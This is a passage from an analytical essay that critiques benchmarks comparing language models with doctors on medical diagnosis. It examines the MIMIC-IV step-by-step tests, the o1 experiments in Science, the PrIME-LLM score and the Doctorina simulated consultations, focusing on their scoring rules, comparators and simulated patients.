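The doctors received all the information at once, and none took the step-by-step version. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an essay by one of the study's researchers, compares the models' best step-by-step score of 54.9% with the doctors' 89% and calls the gap large. However, nobody measured how many points the doctors would have lost if they had needed to ask for the information. The doctors and models were compared under the same protocol only when both had full information.

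The step-by-step version can also be easier than it sounds, because the history comes from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the cases. The opening history already reports an ultrasound that showed gallstones and a widened bile duct, and a CT scan that confirmed them, so a model given this case has important scan results before it requests any information.

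### Guidelines as a checklist

Hager and colleagues also checked the models' requests and treatment plans against published guidelines for the four diseases. The guidelines all recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one first for 97% of patients, OASST for 80% and WizardLM for 53%.

No model consistently ordered all the recommended kinds of laboratory test, whereas the hospital's doctors had ordered all of them for every patient. This comparison favours the doctors, because the hospital's records cover the whole stay, including any tests done after the diagnosis, while a model's list ends when it gives a diagnosis.

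The researchers then gave the models individual laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked them to classify each result as low, normal or high. OASST, the best of the three, recognised 77% of the high results and 70% of the low ones. WizardLM recognised only 24% of the high ones. The task requires no medical knowledge, so unfamiliar diseases or missing records cannot explain these failures.

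To score the models' treatment recommendations, Hager and colleagues counted only patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly and who had either needed the treatment according to the guidelines or received it. The models recommended removing the appendix for about 97% of the appendicitis patients who had the operation. They did much worse on severe disease. The three models together had 31 chances to recommend removing part of the colon for patients with diverticulitis who had needed it, and did so three times.

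Other omissions are harder to interpret. The models mentioned fluids, pain relief or monitoring for only 3% to 10% of the appendicitis patients. A surgeon writing a brief plan might also write only "remove the appendix" and take the rest for granted. Without treatment plans from doctors who had received the same instructions, we can't tell how much of this was ignorance and how much was brevity.

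### The order and amount of information

Presenting the same examination, laboratory results and scans in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The largest changes for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" also lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

Extra information often made the models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 percentage points more accurately from the history and laboratory results alone than from the complete record. For cholecystitis, its accuracy was 18.5 points higher with only the history and scans. To benefit from this, a doctor would have to guess the disease before deciding which information to give the model.

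Averaged over the four diseases, the effect of order was between 3.5 and 8.4 points. This could change the ranking of the models, but it was too small to explain the doctors' lead.

### Choices that helped the doctors or the models

The choice of models probably helped the doctors most. The database's terms of use prohibited sending records to outside companies' servers, which ruled out GPT-4. All five models were versions of Llama 2, which researchers could download and run themselves. On a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 2 scored 58.4% and GPT-4 scored 90.2%. Hager and colleagues had good reasons to respect the terms and to avoid models whose training data they could not inspect, but they drew a conclusion about language models in general from one family that was already far behind the best.

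The models were also limited to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2,400 words, for input and output combined, while the doctors could read the whole record. The average full-information case took up 2,080 tokens and the longest 15,023. When a case was too long, the model had to summarise the scan reports, and occasionally the program cut words from the summary.

Having only four main diagnoses may also have helped the doctors. A doctor who works through 100 patients can notice that appendicitis and pancreatitis keep recurring, even with decoys among them. The models started afresh with each patient, so they could not learn this pattern.

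Selecting patients by their final diagnosis made the test easier for both doctors and models. Like Microsoft's set of published cases, the test left out people whose illness went away or was never explained, so it could not measure how often a model raises false alarms. Hager and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report accuracy separately for each disease. The 20 decoys could have provided a small check on false alarms, but the published comparison leaves them out.

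### Newer models on the same records

Later studies have used the dataset in different ways, so their scores aren't all comparable. *MedGuideX* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 full-information cases, asks for the "most severe pathology" and has a language model mark the answers.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, stayed closer to the step-by-step version. They tested eight newer models on 1,190 of the patients, using their institution's secure servers to access the commercial ones. Accuracy ranged from 61.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 78.0% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures weight every patient equally. Weighted the same way, the counts Hager and colleagues published give accuracies of 60% for OASST, 59% for WizardLM and 51% for Llama 2 Chat.

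The most direct comparison between generations is with Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters (70 billion) as the Llama 2 models. It scored 75%, about 24 points above Llama 2 Chat. The two studies used different instructions and different programs to retrieve results, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The newer models still misread laboratory results, correctly classifying between 72% and 85% of them as low, normal or high.

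Ren and colleagues later tested their system, DxEvolve, on the 80 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed. DxEvolve uses downloadable models and gathers information step by step. With the best of these models, it scored 90.4%, against the doctors' 88.8%, a difference of about one patient in 80. The doctors' score comes from the 2024 study, in which they received all the information at once, which should have made their task easier. Ren and colleagues therefore call that score an anchor, not a head-to-head comparison.

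DxEvolve could search medical guidelines and research papers, and it had to consult a store of lessons written after it had worked through other patients' cases in the dataset. Each of those patients had one of the same four diseases, and the lessons often name the correct diagnosis. The system could therefore learn the short list of likely diagnoses that the decoys were meant to hide from the doctors.

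On another 400 patients from the dataset, the lessons raised accuracy by an average of 9.1 points. At a Chinese hospital, the lessons raised accuracy by 5 points for the diseases they covered and by 4.5 points for two they did not, liver abscess and urinary infection. This suggests that roughly half of the benefit came from general diagnostic skill and the rest was specific to the Boston records. Without the lessons, DxEvolve might well have scored below the doctors on the 80 patients, but probably far above the models of 2024.

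### Which conclusions still hold

It is no longer true in general that language models diagnose these patients much worse than doctors. Hager and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a heading in their January 2024 preprint, *Evaluating and Mitigating Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Making*, they called language models "hasty and unsafe clinical decision makers". In the journal version, they added the word "current" and suggested that future models might soon match or outperform trainee doctors.

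It is less clear whether models still lose accuracy when they have to gather information themselves. DxEvolve did better gathering information step by step than the same underlying models did with the full record, but it had lessons and guidelines that those models lacked. The loss is therefore avoidable, but a newer model without such help might still lose accuracy.

The models diagnosed hastily partly because of their instructions. Ren and colleagues told their system to request an examination, a laboratory test and a scan before every diagnosis, and its requests followed the guidelines more closely than the original step-by-step method's did. But a system can still make dangerous decisions before reaching a correct diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 heart patients' hospital stays from MIMIC-IV and rated each decision that AI systems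 made. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 76.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

The data terms again limited Chen and colleagues to models they could run themselves, and the ones they used on these records were fairly small. On records from a Chinese hospital, where they could also test stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 55.2%. A stay counts toward these percentages if it includes even one bad decision. The percentages cover only AI systems, so they don't show that doctors would have done better. The most common failures were leaving out urgent actions and settling on a diagnosis too early, much as Hager and colleagues had found in the older models.

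The case for measuring the steps as well as the diagnosis therefore still holds for models newer than the ones that prompted it. But good scores on the steps can't replace a test of the diagnosis. Bedi and colleagues built a team from the model that ordered tests most efficiently, the one that read laboratory results best and the one that diagnosed most accurately. That team diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, while a team of individually weaker models reached 77.4%.

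## Two studies of April 2026 with opposite verdicts

In April 2026, two teams with strong ties to Harvard's teaching hospitals published large studies of how language models reason about patients. On 13 April, Rao, Esmail and colleagues reported in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that 21 models were poor at differential diagnosis and not ready to make decisions about patients without supervision. On 30 April, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that OpenAI's o1 models had outperformed doctors across six experiments.

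The two teams set different tasks and used almost opposite rules to mark a list of possible diagnoses. Weaker models can't explain the difference in verdicts, because Rao and colleagues tested o1 itself, as well as newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### The six experiments in *Science*

Brodeur and colleagues used o1-preview, an early release of o1, in five experiments and the full o1 in the sixth. The table gives the main result of each experiment.

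| Experiment | Cases | o1 models | Doctors | When the doctors took the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal puzzles | 143 | Right diagnosis in the list for 78.3% | Lower than o1-preview on the 101 cases they shared | Earlier study |
| Written reasoning | 20, in four stages | 78 of 80 answers perfect | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 | Earlier study |
| Management | 5 | 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 | Earlier study |
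| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 | Earlier study |
| Estimates of probability | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied more | Earlier study |
| Emergency patients | 76 | 67.1% at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% at triage | Same study |

In the journal puzzles, o1-preview also had to choose the next tests. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of 136 cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%.

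The written reasoning cases came from NEJM Healer, a course in which students and doctors practise on virtual patients. The markers used a ten-point scale to score how well each answer set out its reasoning, so a doctor who thinks clearly but writes a terse note can lose points. On the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, diseases too dangerous to overlook. From the first information about each patient, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors or GPT-4 did.

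In the probability experiment, clinicians and o1-preview estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. An expert panel had derived the reference values from published research. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimates for each case. In one case, the reference range for the chance of heart disease after a positive stress test was 2% to 11%. The median estimate was 10.9% for o1-preview and 70% for the clinicians. In another, the chance of a urinary infection after a positive test was at most 8.3%. The clinicians' estimate was 80% and o1-preview's was 90%, so both were far too high and the model's error was larger.

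The title of the *Science* version no longer includes "superhuman", but Brodeur and colleagues still write in the abstract that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments. That claim is too strong for the cannot-miss diagnoses and the urinary infection case. In their discussion, they acknowledge that o1-preview showed no robust improvement over earlier models on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases.

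Allen Li argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) that the scoring rules reward long lists, that most of the doctors' scores come from earlier studies, and that the model's lead shrinks as more information becomes available. These criticisms also appeared as an online letter at *Science*. The management cases are the best place to examine the first two.

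### Management cases: 89% against 34%

The five management cases come from a randomised trial with 92 doctors, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They concern decisions on which good doctors can differ, such as what to do about a lump in the lung found by chance on a scan. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and websites, and half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to five cases, received each case in parts, and couldn't go back to change an answer.

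For each case, five experts agreed on a rubric that gives points for every answer they considered reasonable. The trial's supplement includes one full rubric, for a 72-year-old woman who has short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, after gallbladder surgery. It has 23 possible points and no deductions. Recommending a blood thinner earns two points, and choosing a suitable one earns three. Twelve points are for naming considerations, such as the patient's preferences, the standard scores for stroke and bleeding risk, the cost of a heart monitor and the uses of its results.

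The supplement also includes two doctors' answers. One doctor, who scored 8 of 23, chose a suitable drug and monitor but advised against starting the drug yet and listed four brief factors that aren't in the rubric. The other wrote several times as much and scored 21. That answer included two blood tests for which the rubric has no specific item, and a suggestion to start a blood thinner after episodes of 20 seconds or less, which some doctors would consider premature. The doctor lost no points for either. GPT-4's answer to the same case justified its choice of drug partly by the woman's stage 2 kidney disease, which isn't in the printed case, and the rubric has no deduction for that either.

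Li gives a more extreme example from another of the five cases. The first question in that case, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, spreads 19 points over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. Li also found the pattern in the journal puzzles. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated". The markers rated the plan as helpful, one step below the top score, because their scale had no penalty for excess.

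Goh and colleagues say they limited the points for each question to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. In the printed rubric, a doctor who suggests a heart ultrasound, a blood electrolyte test and a search for other triggers gets two points instead of three. The limits cap what an answer can earn for one kind of suggestion, but a long answer can still earn more by covering more kinds.

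Their preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), explains more candidly that a higher score reflects a more comprehensive answer and that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. It adds that doctors with GPT-4 may have scored better only because their answers were longer. The doctors' 34% therefore means that a typical answer, written in about ten minutes, contained a third of everything the panel thought reasonable to mention. It is not evidence that the doctors mismanaged two-thirds of the patients.

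A rough estimate from the trial suggests that length doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the doctors, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 0.3 percentage points higher. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, o1-preview scored 48.4 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4. At the doctors' rate, it would have needed about 16,000 extra characters per case, or some 2,500 words, to gain that much from length, and it is unlikely to have written that much more than they did. But the rate comes from doctors' answers, and a model that adds a new checklist item in every sentence may gain more points per character.

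GPT-4's score is also evidence that length is not the full explanation. Working alone, GPT-4 had a median score of 42%, compared with 89% for o1-preview, so writing like a language model was evidently not enough for a high score.

### Doctors from an earlier study

The jump from 42% to 89% between two models from the same company is suspicious because the markers also changed. Goh and colleagues' markers graded the doctors' and GPT-4's answers together, without knowing which were which. Two different doctors later graded o1-preview's answers, with no doctors' answers mixed in. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.71), but they could still have been more generous than the first group, which would exaggerate o1-preview's lead over both GPT-4 and the doctors.

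Li is therefore right that historical comparators weaken this result, but wrong that the earlier doctors worked on different cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same five cases and used the same rubrics, but the markers and the conditions differed. The doctors had an hour and saw each case in parts. The prompt in the trial's supplement, which Brodeur and colleagues reused, appears to give a model the whole case at once, so it can read about later events before answering the earlier questions.

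Brodeur and colleagues could easily test the effect of the change of markers by having the new markers grade a sample of the doctors' old answers, mixed at random with o1-preview's and with anything that reveals the source removed. If the doctors still scored about 34%, the change of markers would no longer be a concern. Without such a check, the management cases show that o1-preview gave much more complete answers than the doctors, but not that patients would have done better on its advice, because the rubric doesn't deduct marks for harmful suggestions.

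### Six unpublished cases: 97% against 74%

The six diagnostic cases come from another randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Its 50 doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training, had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use reference works and the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 preprint could not use reference works or the internet.

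Long lists are less of an advantage under this rubric. Each participant names three possible diagnoses, gives the findings for and against each, picks the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps. Diagnoses and steps beyond those limits earn no points. Most of the points are for the reasoning and only two are for the final diagnosis, so a score of 74% does not mean that doctors diagnosed 74% of the patients correctly.

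The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and o1-preview later scored 97%. The adjusted difference between o1-preview and the doctors without GPT-4 was 20.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9, p = 0.055). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 18 such studies, slightly more often than the usual threshold of one in 20 for statistical significance.

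Li counts this 20-point lead among the results in which the model's advantage was "small or absent", but 20 points is not small. The result is uncertain because Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on only six cases, once each. Goh and colleagues had run GPT-4 three times per case, and its smaller lead of 16 points over the same doctors was statistically significant (p = 0.03). It would be odd to conclude that GPT-4 beat the doctors but o1-preview, which scored higher, did not.

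These cases also help test Li's claim that the scoring rules produce the model's advantage. With the list limited to three diagnoses, the model's lead fell from 48 points to 20. The drop fits Li's explanation, though the cases, tasks and markers also differed. The results for cannot-miss diagnoses fit it less well. Li treats these diagnoses as a measure of focused judgement, but a longer list is more likely to include them. If o1-preview owed its results mainly to long lists, it should have had a clear advantage on these diagnoses, and it did not.

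Li points out that o1-preview's score on 101 cases from the journal puzzles rose from 66.3% when only its first diagnosis counted to 81.2% when its first ten did. The difference is a fair measure of what the longer list adds. But Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview beat the doctors on both measures, so it would still have outscored them if everyone had been allowed only one diagnosis.

### Doctors who had GPT-4

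Goh and colleagues designed the diagnostic trial to test whether GPT-4 helps doctors, and found no clear benefit. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it (confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Still, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The researchers had refined theirs over several attempts, while the doctors received no training and about a third had used ChatGPT at most once. The trial did not test this or any other explanation.

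In the management trial, GPT-4 did raise the doctors' average, by 6.5 points (3.7 after adjusting for the length of their answers), and brought them level with GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that doctors may have unconsciously deferred to the program. That is possible for the management cases, but in the diagnostic trial the doctors clearly did not just adopt its answers, or they would have scored closer to 92%. Neither trial supports the assumption that a doctor with a model will do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

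### Emergency patients at three stages

The emergency experiment avoids the problem of historical comparators. Brodeur and colleagues took a random sample of patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The *Science* version has results for 76 of them. o1, the older GPT-4o and two senior doctors read the same records from three stages of each patient's visit, and each listed possible diagnoses at every stage. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

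Software converted every list to plain disease names, to hide who had written it, and kept at most five names per list. Two other doctors, who had read each patient's full record and settled the final diagnosis, then scored each list from zero to five. A list counted as correct if it scored four or five, which meant that it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
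| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Li writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list for 67.1% of the patients at triage. This misreads the measure, which counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of up to five. The five-diagnosis cap makes the comparison much fairer than unlimited lists would, but the lists could still differ in length. A doctor who stopped after two diagnoses had two chances to be right, while the model had five if it filled its list.

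o1's lead over the doctors did narrow, as Li describes, but not steadily. Between triage and the emergency doctor's examination, its lead over the first doctor went from nine patients to eight, while its lead over the second grew from 13 to 15. At admission, the leads shrank to two patients over the first doctor and nine over the second. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Li calls o1 and the doctors equivalent at admission, but the data don't establish that. With 76 patients, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance, and o1 was still nine patients ahead of one of the doctors.

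The narrowing may also be due to what the records contained at each stage. According to the preprint, the information at triage consisted mainly of a nurse's notes, vital signs and presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's account of the case, including that doctor's reasoning. By admission, o1 and the two doctors could also read the ward team's assessment and plan, and repeating the team's leading diagnosis would often have given the right answer. The last stage therefore partly measures how well o1 and the two doctors could use someone else's diagnosis, and the first is a better test of their own diagnostic ability.

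Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and whether to admit the patient. As in Microsoft's emergency test, the hospital had admitted every patient, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. Xing also noted that the study does not analyze which groups of patients the model got wrong, such as older people or those who don't speak English.

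The comparison is still the strongest in the paper. The doctors and o1 worked from the same records, and the markers did not know the source of most lists. The two markers gave identical scores to only 54% of the lists (κ = 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion, so some scores are debatable. The results are good evidence that o1 wrote better lists than these two doctors when there was little information. But two doctors are too few to represent the profession, especially since one scored nine points higher than the other at admission.

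### Full credit only for a perfect list

Rao and colleagues based their unfavourable verdict on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that publishes interactive cases online. In each vignette, the model is first given the patient's history, symptoms and examination, and asked which diagnoses to consider. Later questions cover which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A fifth category covers other questions about clinical reasoning. The models received the information in stages and kept the earlier parts of the conversation. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, a model received the next stage even if it had failed the one before.

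The manual's questions are multiple choice, with an instruction to select every answer that applies. Medical students compared each model's response with the options. A response failed unless it included all the right options and none of the wrong ones. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports, from the study's abstract, that by this rule every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions.

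The models had some idea of what might be wrong with the patients, even though their failure rate was 80%. With partial credit, their accuracy on the same questions was about 75%, according to Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*. The two figures are compatible because a model fails a question if it misjudges any of the options. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each of them correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right in 0.75⁶, or 18%, of cases and fails the other 82%. The failure rate rises with the number of options, even if the model judges each option just as accurately.

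This also makes it harder to compare the stages of a case. A question about the differential diagnosis has several right answers, while one about the final diagnosis may have only one, so an all-or-nothing rule gives a model more ways to fail on the differential. Rao and colleagues also found lower accuracy on differential diagnosis when they analyzed individual questions, so the weakness is probably real, but the difference between more than 80% and less than 40% exaggerates it.

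Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it omits a disease or adds an unnecessary one, and adding one is the opposite of settling too soon.

Rao and colleagues also turned off web search and did not turn on the optional settings that let a model reason at length before it answers. They describe the results as a baseline, not the best the models can do. Brodeur and colleagues ran their models with reasoning effort set to high, according to Li. The vignettes are public, so memorisation may have raised the scores.

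### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combined the five categories in a score called PrIME-LLM, short for Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs. They draw a chart with five equally spaced axes and mark the model's accuracy in one category on each. Lines between neighbouring marks form a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy. If the accuracies are *a* to *e*, in order around the chart, the calculation reduces to:

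PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

The 21 models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, while their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Rao and colleagues say that the new score separates the models better and rewards balanced performance, but most of the difference seems to come from squaring. A model with the same accuracy in every category scores the square of that accuracy, so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 give scores of 0.66 and 0.81. Squaring lowers all the scores and spreads them out without adding any information about balance. The two measures also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98.

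The penalty for one weak category is small. A model with 90% accuracy in all five categories scores 0.81, while a model with the same average but 100% in four categories and 50% in the fifth scores 0.80. With two weak categories, the score depends on whether they are next to each other on the chart. A model with 50% in two categories and 100% in the other three scores 0.65 if the weak ones are neighbours and 0.60 if they are not. A hospital would learn more from a table of the five accuracies than from the combined score.

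### No doctors took the second test

Rao and colleagues did not give the 29 vignettes to any doctors. They say that the study was not designed to compare models with humans, and that PrIME-LLM is not intended to show whether models are equal or inferior to clinicians. They still contrast models that settle too soon with clinicians who keep an open mind, but they measured only the models. Doctors might have failed 30% or 90% of the differential diagnosis questions under the same rule.

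The study can still support a warning, because it matters whether an unsupervised model overlooks diseases, regardless of how well doctors would have done. But the study's failure rate also counts harmless additions, so it is a poor measure of how often a model overlooks diseases.

### One answer under both rules

An invented case shows how much the marking rules alone can change the result. A 60-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain two weeks after a knee replacement. A contestant has to list the diagnoses to consider and names five. The question in the style of the MSD Manual has eight options.

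| Option | In the answer key | In the contestant's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | Yes | Yes, first |
| Heart attack | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| Collapsed lung | Yes | Yes |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | Yes | No |
| Pericarditis (an inflamed lining of the heart) | No | Yes |
| Acid reflux | No | No |
| Shingles | No | No |

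A scan then shows a pulmonary embolism. Under Brodeur and colleagues' rule, the list gets five points out of five because it contains the exact diagnosis. It would get the same score even if pulmonary embolism came last. Under Rao and colleagues' rule, the same list fails for two reasons, because it leaves out aortic dissection and because it includes pericarditis. If each option earns credit separately, the list scores six out of eight, or 75%.

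If a contestant gave answers of this quality for every patient, Brodeur and colleagues would report an accuracy of 100%, and Rao and colleagues a failure rate of 100%. If the contestant had listed exactly the five diagnoses in the key, but the woman turned out to have a rare disease missing from it, the list would instead pass under Rao and colleagues' rule and fail under Brodeur and colleagues'.

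Both rules miss something that matters for the patient. Brodeur and colleagues' rule takes no account of the missing aortic dissection, although blood thinners, the usual treatment for a clot, can be disastrous for someone with a torn artery. Rao and colleagues' rule treats that omission and the addition of pericarditis as equally serious. The count of cannot-miss diagnoses in the *Science* paper comes closer to what a doctor would want to know, since it would reflect the omission but not the addition.

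A hurried doctor might write only "pulmonary embolism, get a scan". That answer would also get full marks under the rule by which o1 scored well, but it would fail under the rule by which the 21 models scored poorly.

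## One company's system, eight doctors and four models in simulated consultations

A company in Cyprus tested its medical chatbot, Doctorina, against eight doctors in Poland and four general-purpose language models. All of them held typed consultations in Polish with simulated patients, drawn from the same 150 cases, and had to ask for the information they needed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Doctorina named the right diagnosis in 82.0% of the cases, the four models in 66.7% to 78.7%, and the doctors in 57.0%.

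Doctors took the test themselves, unlike in Rao and colleagues' study, and they took it for this study, unlike most of the doctors in Brodeur and colleagues' paper. The doctors and AI systems followed a shared protocol, but they differed in who marked them, how much practice they had and how many attempts they got. Most of the researchers had ties to the company.

### Inventing 150 patients

Clinicians from outside the company wrote the cases. The mix of diseases followed the number of patients Poland's public health system treated for each diagnosis in 2024, so it is much closer to what a family doctor sees than a set of journal puzzles is. The researchers left out visits that ended with only a symptom on record, such as an unexplained headache, so this test, like the earlier ones, could not measure false alarms.

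Each case opens with a complaint of one or two sentences. When asked, the simulated patient may reveal more from a set of facts, such as symptoms, medicines, earlier illnesses and existing test results. A separate answer key gives one main diagnosis, a list of plausible alternatives, and suitable tests and treatment. The author of the case and two other clinicians had to agree on every part of it.

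The writer of a synthetic case chooses the disease, so nobody can discover later that the patient had something else. But the written facts may fit another disease equally well. The two extra clinicians offer limited protection against this because they reviewed a proposed answer instead of making their own diagnosis. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every doctor who saw the case missed it too. These cases may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. One advantage of newly written cases is that the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

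OpenAI's o3 played the patient. Its instructions were to answer briefly and truthfully, keep to the facts of the case, and say when those facts did not answer a question. Microsoft's Gatekeeper, by contrast, could invent missing results. If a message contained several unrelated questions, o3 answered only the first one or two.

The part of Doctorina that plays the doctor also ran on o3, and consultations may go unusually well when the same model plays both doctor and patient. In *AgentClinic* (2024), an earlier set of simulated consultations, GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, and 48% and 46% when two other models did. Those two models may have been worse at playing patients, and one tended to repeat the doctor's questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), changing the patient's model changed diagnostic accuracy by at most two points. An effect as large as the one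 in *AgentClinic* could account for Doctorina's lead of 3.3 points over the best rival model, but not for its lead of 25 points over the doctors.

Simulated patients are also easier to talk to than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 models that simulate users on the same non-medical tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative, and gave more information at the start. In psychiatry, *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that real people's answers to questionnaires varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of simulated patients with the same total score.

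*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) made simulated patients forgetful, vague, anxious or reluctant to admit things, while keeping the medical facts largely the same. The diagnostic accuracy of seven downloadable models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, with the best falling from 84.5% to 69.2%. The study tested no doctors, so we don't know whether they would lose as much. Doctors deal with such patients every day, so testing them on simulated patients who answer clearly may hide an advantage they have over the models. Nkansah and colleagues did not score how realistically o3 played its part.

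### Diagnoses and plans

| | Right main diagnosis | Main diagnosis right or a listed alternative | Tests (0–100) | Treatment (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
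| Eight doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The first column is top-1 accuracy. The second also counts a main diagnosis as correct if it is among the answer key's plausible alternatives. Unlike top-k accuracy, it ignores the list of alternatives given by the doctor or AI system. On this broader measure, Doctorina's lead over the doctors shrinks from 25.0 to 12.3 points, and the doctors move ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. About two-thirds of the doctors' wrong answers were diseases that the case writers thought worth considering. For a real patient, the harm from such a mistake would depend on whether the doctor corrected it after the next test.

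The broader measure was not in the original plan. The protocol named top-1 and top-3 accuracy as the two main outcomes, but the reviewers' records lacked the information needed to calculate top-3 accuracy. Nkansah and colleagues chose the new order of outcomes afterwards and acknowledge that this weakens the study as confirmation of a prediction.

The reviewers rated each contestant's proposed tests and treatment from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The researchers converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100:

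score = 100 × (5 − average rating) / 4

The doctors' treatment score of 61.2 therefore corresponds to an average rating of 2.55, about halfway between good and adequate. The share of low ratings is more worrying. Reviewers rated 26.3% of the doctors' treatment plans as poor or very poor, against 7.3% of Doctorina's and 5.3% of Claude Opus 5's. Some of the doctors' poor ratings may again be due to brevity, since reviewers could rate a plan as poor for important omissions.

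A correct diagnosis did not reliably come with a good plan for tests and treatment. For Doctorina, the correlation between getting the main diagnosis right and the plan's score was 0.24 for tests and 0.14 for treatment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 23 of 149 cases, Doctorina had the right diagnosis but at least one part of its plan was rated below good. In another 14, its diagnosis was wrong but both parts of the plan were rated good or excellent.

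The weak correlation doesn't show that the diagnosis matters little for treatment. Reviewers rated the plans independently of whether the diagnosis was right, which lowers the correlation. Most of Doctorina's plans also received the top rating, so the ratings varied little, which limits the correlation further. And two diseases that are easy to confuse often require the same first tests.

### Two groups of markers

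The reviewers could see who or what had produced each answer. Doctors in training marked the answers from Doctorina and the eight doctors, usually one reviewer per answer. They were supposed to pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The records do not show how many reviewers took part or which answers each one marked. They also contain only one rating per answer, so nobody can calculate how well the reviewers agreed.

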